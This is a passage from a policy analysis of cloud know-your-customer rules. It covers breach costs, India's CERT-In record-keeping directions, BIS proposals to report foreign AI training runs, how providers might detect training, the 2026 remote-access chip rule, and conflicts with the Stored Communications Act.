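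The criminals got no passwords, but they used the personal details to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. Coinbase promised to reimburse the victims, and in 2025 it paid $311.2 million in reimbursements and direct legal costs, according to the annual report reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). That is about $4,500 for each person in the leak. A leak at a cloud company would probably cost less per person, because most cloud customers don't keep money in their accounts. But a caller who knows a customer's full name, address and login times could pose as the host's support staff and persuade the customer to give them access to the servers.

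The Record also reported fears of violence, because kidnappers had recently attacked people in the cryptocurrency industry and their relatives. It didn't link any of those attacks to the stolen data.

Customers later sued TaskUs, a Coinbase contractor, for negligence, which TaskUs denied. An unnamed person familiar with the incident told Fortune (2025) that the hackers had also targeted other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully. Indian police arrested a former Coinbase support agent in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

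The 2024 proposal calls for encryption and for limits on which employees can see the records. Encryption would have done little to stop the Coinbase agents, because support staff have to read customer records to do their jobs. A company can limit how many records each agent opens and watch for unusual patterns, but it can't remove their access entirely.

The largest of the three leaks came from a company whose business is checking IDs. In September 2026, a criminal marketplace called Nexus, which has ties to Russia, offered more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driver's licenses. Arghire (2026) reported in *153 Million Driver License Images Offered on Dark Web* that the scans probably came from the verification firm IDScan and that the FBI is investigating. McConvey (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, puts the total at 170 million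 documents. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person may have shown a license to several businesses.

IDScan confirmed that an intruder may have copied information, including full names and license numbers, from its customers' accounts on its cloud platform. It didn't say how many people were affected or how the intruder got in. Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* that the company had posted its notice on 4 September with an instruction for search engines not to list the page. The documented harm so far is the sale of the scans. Later frauds will be hard to trace to this leak because the same licenses may have leaked elsewhere.

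IDScan's case also shows the risk of storing many companies' records in one place, which the formula leaves out. If fifty small hosts use the same vendor to store their customers' passports, a thief may need only one break-in to get them all, instead of fifty. A specialist vendor may well have better security than a ten-person hosting firm, so the expected number of leaked records could still fall, but the largest possible leak would be much bigger.

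McConvey expected the breach to renew the debate over whether companies should store raw images at all. Companies could keep the images in encrypted vaults, replace them with tokens (reference codes that are useless to a thief on their own), or delete them quickly. Discord later tested the verification company Persona with a small number of users, and said that Persona could store their information for up to seven days before deleting it, according to Fortune (2026).

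The cloud provider in the example above takes on 200,000 new customers a year. If all of them send a passport scan and the provider deletes each one after seven days, it holds about 200,000 × 7/365 ≈ 3,800 scans at a time. With a 2 percent chance of a breach, the expected loss is about 77 scans a year, compared with 28,000 if it keeps every scan until two years after the account closes. A breach would still expose the other details in the file. A thief with continuing access could also copy scans as they came in. The Coinbase theft went on for about five months, and over a period that long this provider would receive more than 80,000 passport scans.

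### India's five-year rule

Since 2022, India has required cloud companies to keep customer records for five years. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that handles cyberattacks, issued the requirement on 28 April that year because investigators often couldn't get the information they needed from providers. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) also cover data centers, virtual private server hosts and virtual private network (VPN) services, which hide customers' internet addresses from the websites they visit.

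These providers must record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the dates of service, the reason for hiring the service and the customer's "ownership pattern". They must also record the IP addresses the customer is given or uses, the email and IP addresses used to register, and the time of registration. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

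The rule covers every customer, whereas the 2024 American proposal was limited to foreigners. It also requires providers to record why the customer wants the service, which isn't on the American list. But it doesn't list payment details, and the only sign-in it expressly requires providers to log is the one at registration. The directions don't explain how to validate a name. Their list of acceptable documents, such as passports and driving licenses, is attached to a separate clause about cryptocurrency businesses, so a cloud company has to decide for itself whether a confirmed phone number is enough. The clause on customer records doesn't set a security standard, so that has to come from other Indian law.

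The directions also require providers and many other organizations to keep logs of their computer systems in India for 180 days (Internet Society, 2022). CERT-In can order companies to provide information for responding to cyber incidents, sometimes in near real time, and the directions don't require it to go to a judge first.

Most of the directions took effect in late June 2022. CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave small businesses until 25 September to comply, and gave all providers the same deadline to start validating names, addresses and phone numbers. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time), and those responsible could be jailed for up to a year, according to Inc42's *What Do India's New VPN Guidelines Mean For VPN Service Providers*. Parliament raised the maximum fine to 10 million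 rupees in 2023.

VPN companies objected most strongly. Many promise not to keep logs of what their customers do, and the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in pointed out that they did not normally collect the details the directions require. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their physical servers from India in the summer of 2022, and Proton VPN followed in September. Several kept offering Indian IP addresses from servers in places such as Singapore. CERT-In maintained that the rule applied to anyone serving users in India, wherever the servers were, but it is much harder to enforce against a company with no staff or equipment in the country.

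For these services, the rule may have left Indian investigators with less information than before, since the companies moved their machines out of India and still kept no logs. The large cloud companies stayed because they have data centers and business customers in India that they can't easily move, and they already knew who many of those customers were. The Leaflet, an Indian legal publication, questioned how keeping VPN customers' data for five years would improve security.

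SnTHostings, a small Indian hosting company, challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court in September 2022 with help from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group. It argued that CERT-In had exceeded its powers and that the rule violated customers' right to privacy. The court asked the government to respond, but no publicly known ruling has overturned the directions.

There is little public evidence that India enforces the five-year rule. In January 2025 Apple and Google removed several VPN apps, including Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1, from their Indian stores after orders from the Indian government. The government didn't publicly say whether it gave the orders because the VPN providers had failed to keep customer records. No prosecution of a cloud company for breaking the rule is publicly known, so it is hard to say how many smaller hosts comply.

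The directions remain in force in 2026. Under India's data protection act of 2023, companies must erase personal data they no longer need unless another law requires them to keep it, an exception that probably covers these records.

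## How providers detect AI training and what they report

Under India's directions, cloud companies store customer records and hand them over when CERT-In asks. Section 7.308 of the 2024 proposed rule would have made American providers send similar records to the Commerce Department without being asked, whenever they knew that a foreign customer might be training a large AI model. Providers would first have to notice the training, and customers don't normally tell them what they are computing.

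### What section 7.308 would require

Section 7.308, as AGORA reproduces it, covers any deal made by or for a foreigner that leads, or could lead, to someone training a large AI model whose capabilities would be useful in cyberattacks. This isn't limited to cloud rentals. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign startup and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The investor must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the startup will spend the credits on such a model. In another example, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and the deal becomes reportable when the company discovers midway that the model will be more capable than planned.

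A signed agreement to train the model is enough to require a report, so the department could receive one before training begins. The provider would have 15 calendar days to report after the transaction, or after learning about it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have to forward the report within 30 days of the transaction. BIS could then ask for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have another 15 days to answer.

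The proposal takes its definition of "knowledge" from the export regulations. Knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A provider therefore could not safely ignore a foreign customer that kept ten thousand AI chips busy for two months. Section 7.308 would not require providers to monitor every job, but those without an exemption would have to tell the department each year what tools they use to detect large training runs, and could expect questions if they had none.

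Much of the report would repeat the customer's identity file, including the login history. The rest would describe the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and finish dates
- training practices, including the type of chip
- policies for protecting the model's weights (its parameters, which anyone who steals them can use to run the model)
- any security incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to weights or source code

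The training data, the code and the weights themselves are not on the list.

A provider could fill in the chip type from its own records, but it would have to ask the customer about a model stolen years earlier at another host. Many customers would presumably learn of the report that way. The proposal's definition of an identification program mentions notifying customers when their identifying information is disclosed, but section 7.308 does not require providers to tell customers that they have filed a report.

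### Which models the wording covers

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) argued that the trigger could cover almost any large model. The definition's list of ways a model might aid an attack includes social engineering and disinformation as well as finding software flaws. Any model that writes fluent text can draft a phishing email, and one that helps programmers can also help hackers. CDT could not see what size or type of large model would fall outside the definition, so any foreigner who rented enough computing power to train one might end up in a government file.

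This is hard to answer based on capabilities, and it has become harder as models have got better at writing code. But the definition also has a size test. A model must either meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", which has at least tens of billions of parameters, or have "technical parameters of concern", which the proposal does not define. BIS planned to set the exact conditions in interpretive rules. CDT pointed out that BIS had not issued any, and the proposal stalled before it did.

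President Biden's 2023 order gives an idea of how narrow those conditions might have been. Its temporary test combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a cluster in a single data center that had a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the whole cluster would need 29 days to reach the threshold:

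10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

Hardly any cloud customer rents on that scale, so such a threshold would have prevented CDT's worst case. But the proposed rule itself sets no numerical minimum for computing power, and agencies can generally issue interpretive rules without first asking for public comments. Commerce could therefore have started with a high threshold and lowered it later with little warning.

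The penalties would also have led providers to file more reports. A missed report could cost a provider $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a willful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison. The proposal included no penalty for an unnecessary report made in good faith, so a compliance officer in doubt would file one, much as banks do with suspicious activity reports.

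### How a provider can recognize a training run

A provider can learn a good deal about a job without reading the customer's data. The invoice alone gives an upper limit on the size of a training run:

maximum FLOP = chips × seconds rented × peak operations per second

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so together they can perform at most 10,000 × 5,184,000 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the customer trains with 16-bit numbers, the provider could rule out a run above 10²⁶ operations from its bill alone. The chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which raises the limit to about 1.04 × 10²⁶, slightly above that threshold, and the bill doesn't show which number format the customer used.

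The provider then has to distinguish training from other heavy computing work for the few customers who could exceed a threshold. The main alternative is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, and it usually leaves different traces from training.

| Reading | Typical of training | Typical of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Thousands of identical chips in one cluster | Many small groups |
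| Hours billed | Continuous for weeks | Rise and fall with demand |
| Power draw | Regular swings as chips compute and then wait for each other | Irregular, often lower at night |
| Utilization | High and similar on all chips | Varies between chips |
| Network traffic | Heavy between chips, little to the internet | A steady stream of requests and answers |

The power swings occur because each chip processes its own share of the text, and then all the chips exchange their results before any can take the next step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the swings as large enough to threaten the electricity grid. A provider can measure the swings at the power supply without installing monitoring software on the machine.

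Detection methods have been encouragingly accurate, but in much simpler settings than a commercial cloud. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) recorded the power consumption of a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran scientific benchmark programs. They could identify particular programs with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found) of up to 95 percent. The programs were known in advance, and nobody was trying to hide them. Researchers at MIT worked on the more relevant task of recognizing the type of AI model, and in 2022 they released GPU measurements from more than 3,000 labeled jobs so that others could test their own methods. Those jobs also came from a research cluster, where users have no particular reason to disguise their work.

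Detection software that is 95 percent accurate would still raise mostly false alarms if a provider ran it on every customer's jobs. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs in a month, of which 20 are large training runs. If its software recognizes 95 percent of those runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of all other jobs, it would find 19 runs and raise about 5,000 false alarms. If the provider first used invoices to rule out jobs too small to be large training runs, leaving 100 jobs including the 20 runs, the same software would still find 19 but raise only 4 false alarms. The provider therefore gets fewer false alarms by leaving small customers alone, which is also better for their privacy.

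### Where detection fails

Encryption hides what a customer is training much better than it hides the size of the job. Recent Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which encrypts a customer's data while the chip processes it so that the host cannot read it. This may also switch off some of the chip's internal performance readings, but the host still knows how many chips it has rented out, for how long, and how much electricity they use.

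Customers can hide a training run more effectively by splitting it up. A customer who divides a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five providers shows each of them only 2 × 10²⁵. Distance used to make this impractical because the chips have to exchange results so often. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *DiLoCo* (2023) that separate groups of chips can train a language model together while communicating 500 times less, although they tested this on small models. A customer could also open several accounts with one provider. Identity checks help detect this if the provider looks at beneficial owners and the customer has not borrowed somebody else's name. Providers would have to compare customer records to find a run split among them, which would further intrude on the privacy of everyone in those records.

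Since 2024, developers have also begun using much more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts is inference, so for long stretches a training run can look like a chatbot serving the public. Data centers have also begun smoothing out power swings to protect the grid, which removes one of the clearest signs of training even when no one is trying to hide it.

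A provider cannot tell from these readings what a model is for, because a company training a model to translate contracts may rent the same chips for the same number of weeks as one training a model to write malware. The provider could estimate whether a run exceeds a size threshold, but it could not judge the "capabilities" in section 7.308 without asking the customer or inspecting the job's contents.

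### What a report would reveal about unpublished work

A few numbers about a training run can disclose a surprising amount. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a language model makes the best use of a given amount of computing power when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Put into the usual rule of thumb for training FLOP, this gives

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

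From a report of 10²⁶ FLOP, a reader could therefore estimate that the model has about 910 billion parameters and was trained on about 18 trillion tokens of text. The estimate is rough because many developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $140 million. A reader could also guess the product's launch date from the finish date, and the list of beneficial owners may include an investor whom the company has not announced.

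This would be no great loss for some developers. Meta published the computing power and number of chips it used to train Llama 3, and many academic groups describe their training in detail once they have finished. But a report filed within 15 days of a contract would disclose a project to a government foreign to the customer before competitors, and perhaps most of the customer's staff, had heard of it. A European company that competes with American AI developers might reasonably dislike that, even if every official who read the report handled it properly. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but it does not stop the government from using the information itself.

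The security answers may be the most sensitive, because a list of a company's past break-ins and a description of how it protects its model weights would help anyone planning a theft. BIS has an understandable reason to ask, since a hostile state could steal a dangerous model instead of training one. But it would be collecting the weak points of every reporting developer in one place.

### How the 2026 remote-access rule works

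In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the supply of computing power instead of asking providers to recognize training. Without a license, a data center abroad can supply only a limited amount of advanced computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers both direct and indirect access to "significant" computing power. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is based in China. BIS will decide license applications case by case.

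"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This fits the January 2026 chip rule, where the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the H200 among chips with a TPP below 21,000. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 760 chips about seven and a half months, and reaching 10²⁶ would take them more than ten years. The new threshold is far lower than the one in President Biden's order, but the freelance researcher in Lisbon, with eight chips, would still reach only about 1 percent of the new threshold.

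The threshold measures capacity rather than what the customer does with it. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 of these chips to serve a chatbot counts the same as one that rents them to train a new model. The provider can check capacity from its contracts without analyzing power swings.

An operator does need to know which chips to count together. The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data so that they operate as one. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by placing 400 chips in each of two linked buildings. The rule is less clear about whether to combine the computing power used by different customers. BIS's introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Suppose a data center in Japan rents 500 H200 chips to one Chinese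 firm and 400 to an unrelated one. Neither firm exceeds the limit alone, but their combined total of about 14.2 million TPP does. If BIS counts the total, an operator has to ask even modest customers who owns them. Morrison Foerster's lawyers consider the threshold and the method of aggregation key points for public comments.

The duty to get a license can also arise after the chips have arrived. If a data center bought them to serve Japanese banks and later offers a large share of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a license for that change, even if it took no part in the original export. Building the American chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the duty, because the exemption that often covers foreign goods with small amounts of American content does not apply here.

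The rule generally requires little more than information about company ownership and a count of chips, but one exception depends on how the customer uses them. Chinese companies may use the chips without this license for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products shown in an online shop or the posts shown on a social network. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. To rely on the exception, a data center has to know that the customer is running a recommender system and not training a language model on the same machines. It could accept a written promise, but the export regulations' broad definition of knowledge applies here too, so a cautious operator may want the right to monitor the work. The exception could therefore lead to quite close observation of these customers.

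The rule also appears not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought that Chinese companies probably did use American data centers, but that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It suggested that they preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

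### What data centers must find out and whether people are affected

BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. The checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in the restricted countries, which goes further than the license test. Suppose a startup is headquartered in Singapore, has no parent company, and is 15 percent owned by an investor in Shanghai. That stake alone would not make the startup Chinese under the rule, but the data center would still have to look into it, and the investor's name would probably end up in the customer's file.

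Some of this was already customary. In May 2025 BIS published a list of checks it expected companies to make before dealing with new customers or cloud providers in transactions involving advanced chips. The warning signs included a buyer that gave no final installation address and a data center that could not confirm it had the infrastructure to run the chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. The 2026 rule shifts the focus from where the chips go to who uses them afterwards.

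The export regulations generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years, the same period India's rule requires after a customer leaves. A data center that wants to keep serving a large Chinese customer needs a license, and the application is a kind of report because it will presumably have to name that customer. A data center that stays below the limit has no such reason to contact BIS.

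Another part of the rule covers chips going to Singapore and the four other countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion. It makes an exception for American-owned buyers there only if someone regularly reports the shipments. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes monthly reports by the American companies, while Morrison Foerster places the duty on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. An American cloud company that ships chips to its own site in Singapore fits both descriptions.

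The rule mostly does not affect individuals. It classifies customers by where a company is headquartered, not by anyone's nationality, so the rule should not require a Chinese student in Kuala Lumpur to show a passport to rent a few GPUs. It does affect the owners, investors and directors of companies that rent at scale. Data centers might still be stricter than the rule requires. An operator that finds ownership hard to trace could refuse small companies with Chinese founders, even if they are headquartered in Toronto.

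### Reports from developers instead of providers

On 11 September 2024, BIS also proposed a rule that would have made AI developers report on themselves, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies and individuals in the United States, and American companies' foreign branches, would have had to tell BIS every quarter if they had carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report too. BIS would then have sent them questions about the training, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests, and given them 30 days to answer. It expected at most 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

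The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defense, and on President Biden's AI order. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

| | Section 7.308 | September 2024 proposal | 2026 remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who informs the government | Cloud provider | AI developer or cluster owner | Exporter or data center, by applying for a license |
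| Whose activity | Foreign customer's | Its own | Company based in, or with its ultimate parent in, a restricted country |
| Trigger | Training a large model with capabilities useful in cyberattacks | More than 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | More than 12 million TPP of computing power |
| Does anyone have to detect training? | Yes | No | No, except perhaps for the recommender exception |
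| Status | Dormant | Never took effect | In force |

Self-reporting intrudes much less on customers. A developer already knows how many operations it used, so nobody has to monitor its electricity consumption or network traffic to estimate the number. The developer can also decide how to describe its own secrets and mark them confidential. Self-reporting avoids the dispute over whether a cloud company may lawfully give its customers' records to the government, because the developer would be giving its own.

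Relying on developers to report their own training would have missed the people section 7.308 was meant to find. A developer abroad with no American branch had no duty under the September proposal, and a hostile one would have been unlikely to fill in the form honestly. The provider may be the only company in such a deal that BIS can compel to answer. This reason for asking providers is much weaker when the developer is American. BIS could use a provider's invoices to check whether a company's own report was plausible, and would need them only when it had a reason to doubt the report.

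## Whether providers may lawfully send customer records to the government

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, generally forbids cloud companies from giving the government information about their customers without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Section 7.308 would have required them to send customers' names, addresses and payment details to the Commerce Department without one. Several lawyers and advocacy groups argued in 2024 that the department could not lawfully require this. In 2026, members of Congress proposed changing the Act to let cloud companies report some customers.

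### How the Stored Communications Act works

The Act covers companies that carry messages, such as email hosts, and companies that offer a "remote computing service". By the Act's definition, a company offers such a service when it lets members of the public store or process data on its computers through an electronic communications system. In 1986 that might have meant a firm that processed other businesses' payrolls on its mainframe, but the definition also covers a cloud company that rents out servers.

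What a provider may disclose depends on whether the information is contents or records. Contents are what the customer stores, sends or computes, while records are facts about the account, such as who pays for it and when the customer logs in. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, protects material that customers send to a remote computing service and material the service creates by processing it. This fits AI training well, since the customer uploads text and the chips turn it into model weights. The text and the weights would probably both count as contents, although no court is known to have ruled on weights.

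A provider may not give contents to anyone unless an exception applies. The ban on sharing records covers only disclosure to government bodies. As far as this Act is concerned, a cloud company could give a customer's name and address to a marketing firm but not to the Commerce Department.

The Act also protects foreigners, who were the only customers section 7.308 concerned. In 2011, a federal appeals court held in *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* that the Act covered the Hotmail account of an Indian citizen imprisoned in Australia.

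A provider may give customer records to the government if the customer consents, if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, or if disclosure is necessary to run its service or protect its own rights or property. It can therefore report a customer who pays with stolen cards. Otherwise, the government normally has to use legal process. Under the main rules, in section 2703 of the U.S. Code (*Required disclosure of customer communications or records*), investigators must meet stricter requirements to obtain more sensitive data.

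| Legal demand | What the investigator needs | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A grand jury, a trial, or an agency with subpoena power; usually no judge beforehand | Name, address, payment method, length and type of service, session times, assigned network addresses |
| Court order | A judge, and specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other account records, such as logs of administrative actions |
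| Warrant | A judge, and probable cause to believe that the search will produce evidence of a crime | Contents, such as files, code, training data and weights |

The Act's text also lets investigators obtain some contents with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer, but large providers generally insist on a warrant.

If the researcher in Lisbon came under suspicion in a hacking case, a prosecutor could get their name and card number with a subpoena, but would need a warrant to read their code. It is less clear what the prosecutor would need to get the login history. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) thought that the internet addresses in a section 7.308 report might require a court order. The list of records available by subpoena includes session times and temporarily assigned network addresses, so the government could fairly argue that a subpoena is enough for ordinary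 logins. That argument is weaker for a record of every administrative action.

In all these cases, an investigator has to name an account or describe the records they want. Under section 7.308, the provider would instead have selected the customers itself and sent their details to officials who did not already know of them.

### The case against the reporting duty

Salgado and Litt (2024) set out the legal objection in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, six days before the comment period closed. Neither is an obvious opponent of government investigations. Richard Salgado was a computer-crime prosecutor and then spent 13 years running Google's work on law enforcement and information security. Robert Litt was the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence under President Obama.

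They first argue that most companies covered by the proposed rule would also fall under the Act, because the rule's definition of IaaS centers on processing and storage, which a remote computing service also provides. The overlap is imperfect, since BIS also wanted to cover proxies, which may only pass traffic along. But a customer who trains an AI model is plainly renting processing.

The Act forbids a provider from giving the government information pertaining to a customer without legal process, consent or a narrow exception. The rule would require reports containing such information, including the customer's identity, address and means of payment.

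An executive order or a regulation cannot override a statute such as the Stored Communications Act, so the department would need another statute that allows the reports. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Salgado and Litt counter that courts do not normally let a general law override a later, more specific one. Congress never made an exception to the Stored Communications Act for emergencies declared by a president.

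The Act's history supports them on this point. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress added an emergency exception and limited it to danger of death or serious physical injury. In 2015, Congress allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks with the government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". IEEPA contains no such override for customer records.

Salgado and Litt wrote of an "apparent" conflict and allowed that the department might have an explanation. CDT went further, telling BIS that companies would have to violate the Act to comply. It asked BIS to drop the reports, limit them to companies outside the Act, or explain in detail how they could be lawful. The Global Network Initiative also wrote, in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), that the reporting duty "directly conflicts" with the Act. CDT cited Salgado and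 Litt's article, so these opinions are not entirely independent.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) also questioned whether IEEPA lets Commerce regulate dealings entirely among U.S. persons or the transmission of information, both of which it considered central to the proposal. IEEPA expressly bars the president from regulating some personal communications and "informational materials." It is far from clear whether renting a server falls under those exceptions, and the coalition's objection looks weaker than the one based on the Stored Communications Act.

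If the critics are right, a provider that learned of a large foreign training run would face legal risk whether or not it reported the run. Failing to report it could bring the heavy penalties in the proposed rule. The Global Network Initiative warned that senior employees whom a company named as responsible for compliance might be personally liable for some failures. But if the provider did report the run, a customer could sue, and the Stored Communications Act sets minimum damages of $1,000 for a customer entitled to recover.

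The Act does not stop companies from collecting identity data. CDT disliked the record-keeping duties on privacy grounds but accepted that they raised no problem under the Act. Requiring a provider to tell Commerce how many accounts were unverified would not raise one either, because a total identifies nobody. The duty to hand over a list of foreign resellers may raise the same problem as the training reports, because resellers are also customers and the Act does not protect only individuals. CDT limited its objection under the Act to section 7.308.

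### How the government could reply

The government could argue that the Act does not cover some of these companies, because it applies only to services offered "to the public". In 1998 a federal court in Illinois held that a company was not offering such a service when it let a contractor use its internal email system. On similar reasoning, the Act might not cover a data center built for a single AI developer. Nor might it cover an American firm that agrees to train one model for one foreign client, which BIS gave as an example of a reportable deal. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, however, sell computing to practically anyone who can pay, and they would probably still be serving the public if they negotiated a special contract with a large customer.

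More practically, a provider could add a contract term in which foreign customers consent to its reporting large training runs to the Commerce Department. CDT said the consent exception did not apply, which is true of the proposal as BIS wrote it, because nothing in section 7.308 depends on the customer's agreement. But the Act does not forbid providers from making consent a condition of service. A clear term might well hold up for a company spending $100 million on training, since it would have lawyers to read the contract.

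Consent given through the standard terms of a small account would be less convincing. Courts have disagreed about how specific online terms must be, and a vague line about cooperating with the authorities might not be enough. A court might also doubt that consent was voluntary if the government had ordered every American provider to demand it. A corporate customer's consent would cover its own account records, including details of its owners, so an investor could end up in a government file without consenting.

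The emergency exception is a poor fit for these disclosures. President Biden and President Trump both used declared national emergencies to support cloud identity rules, but "emergency" has a different meaning in the Act. The provider must believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A provider might qualify if it found a customer training a model to attack a hospital that week, but it would not qualify if it knew only that a foreign company had rented 50,000 chips.

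The government's best reply probably comes from the text of IEEPA, which Salgado and Litt describe only in general terms. It gives the president a fairly specific power to require any person to provide "complete information" about the transactions it covers, "in the form of reports or otherwise". The department could argue that IEEPA is the more specific law about foreign transactions in an emergency, even if the Stored Communications Act is the more specific one about cloud customers. IEEPA also protects people from liability for what they do in good faith to comply with it, so a provider that filed a report might be safe from its customer's lawsuit, though that protection would not by itself make the rule valid.

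Courts prefer to read two laws so that both have an effect, and they could do so here. IEEPA also allows the government to demand business records, and the Treasury Department uses it to issue administrative subpoenas in sanctions cases. Under the Stored Communications Act, the government can obtain basic subscriber records with an administrative subpoena if a statute authorizes it. Commerce could therefore probably use both laws together to demand the name and payment details of a particular customer it is investigating. This reading would not support a standing order to report everyone who meets a description. It also would not solve the problem that section 7.308 was meant to address, because officials cannot easily subpoena the records of a customer they do not know exists.

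Commerce is not known to have answered these objections. Salgado and Litt pointed out that the proposal and its explanatory notice do not mention the conflict. An agency normally has to respond to significant comments when it issues a final rule, but BIS never issued one, and no court has ruled on the question. The critics appear to have the better argument for ordinary cloud rentals. Their argument is much less certain for private data centers and for large customers who have clearly consented.

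The chip rules that BIS introduced in 2026 mostly avoid this problem. Under the January rule, the chip exporter supplies the list of remote users, and it usually does not host their data. The November rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, requires whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips to get a license. Many of those companies operate entirely abroad, where the Act probably does not bind them. An American cloud company could still face the problem if its license application had to name a customer, but it could ask that customer for permission first.

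The conflict could return if the Remote Access Security Act passes. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) describes the power over remote access that the Act would give BIS. BIS might use that power to demand reports from cloud companies under the 2018 export control statute. Critics could no longer rely on Salgado and Litt's point about the later law, but they could still argue that the Stored Communications Act deals more specifically with customer records.

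### The January 2026 draft

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has tried two different approaches. The first is a draft dated 11 January 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). It would have required the Commerce Secretary to make American IaaS providers verify their foreign customers. If "an entity associated with a specified foreign entity" used the service, the provider would have had to send the verification to the intelligence community and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

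Although the draft's title refers to training AI models, the duty is not limited to training. It would apply to any use of a cloud server by a customer covered by the definition, including running a website or doing a student's homework. The draft also does not specify whether a "verification" is a one-line statement that the provider has checked the customer or a copy of the whole identity file.

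The definition of a "specified foreign entity" comes from the US tax code, where Congress wrote it in 2025 to keep certain foreign-linked businesses from receiving energy tax credits. It covers, among others, Chinese military companies and citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents. On a literal reading, if an Iranian dissident in Lisbon rented a five-dollar server from an American provider, the provider would have to report them to the intelligence agencies. The same would apply to a Chinese graduate student in Boston if the provider counted the student as a foreign customer. The sponsors may not have intended that. The draft has other signs of haste, such as assigning the work to an "Under Secretary for Industry and Commerce", a post that does not exist.

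Commerce would also have worked with the intelligence agencies and CISA to decide whether such customers were using American servers for cyberattacks. If it decided that a customer was doing so, it would have had to ban that customer from the service. The draft provides for no judge, no notice to the customer, no appeal and no limit on what the agencies could do with the data. It does require annual reports to Congress for five years on the share of customers who were specified foreign entities and how many of those had malicious intent.

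The draft makes no exception to the Stored Communications Act. If enacted, though, it would have been more likely than a regulation to override the Act, because it would have been a later statute that dealt specifically with cloud customers.

### The Cloud Security Act

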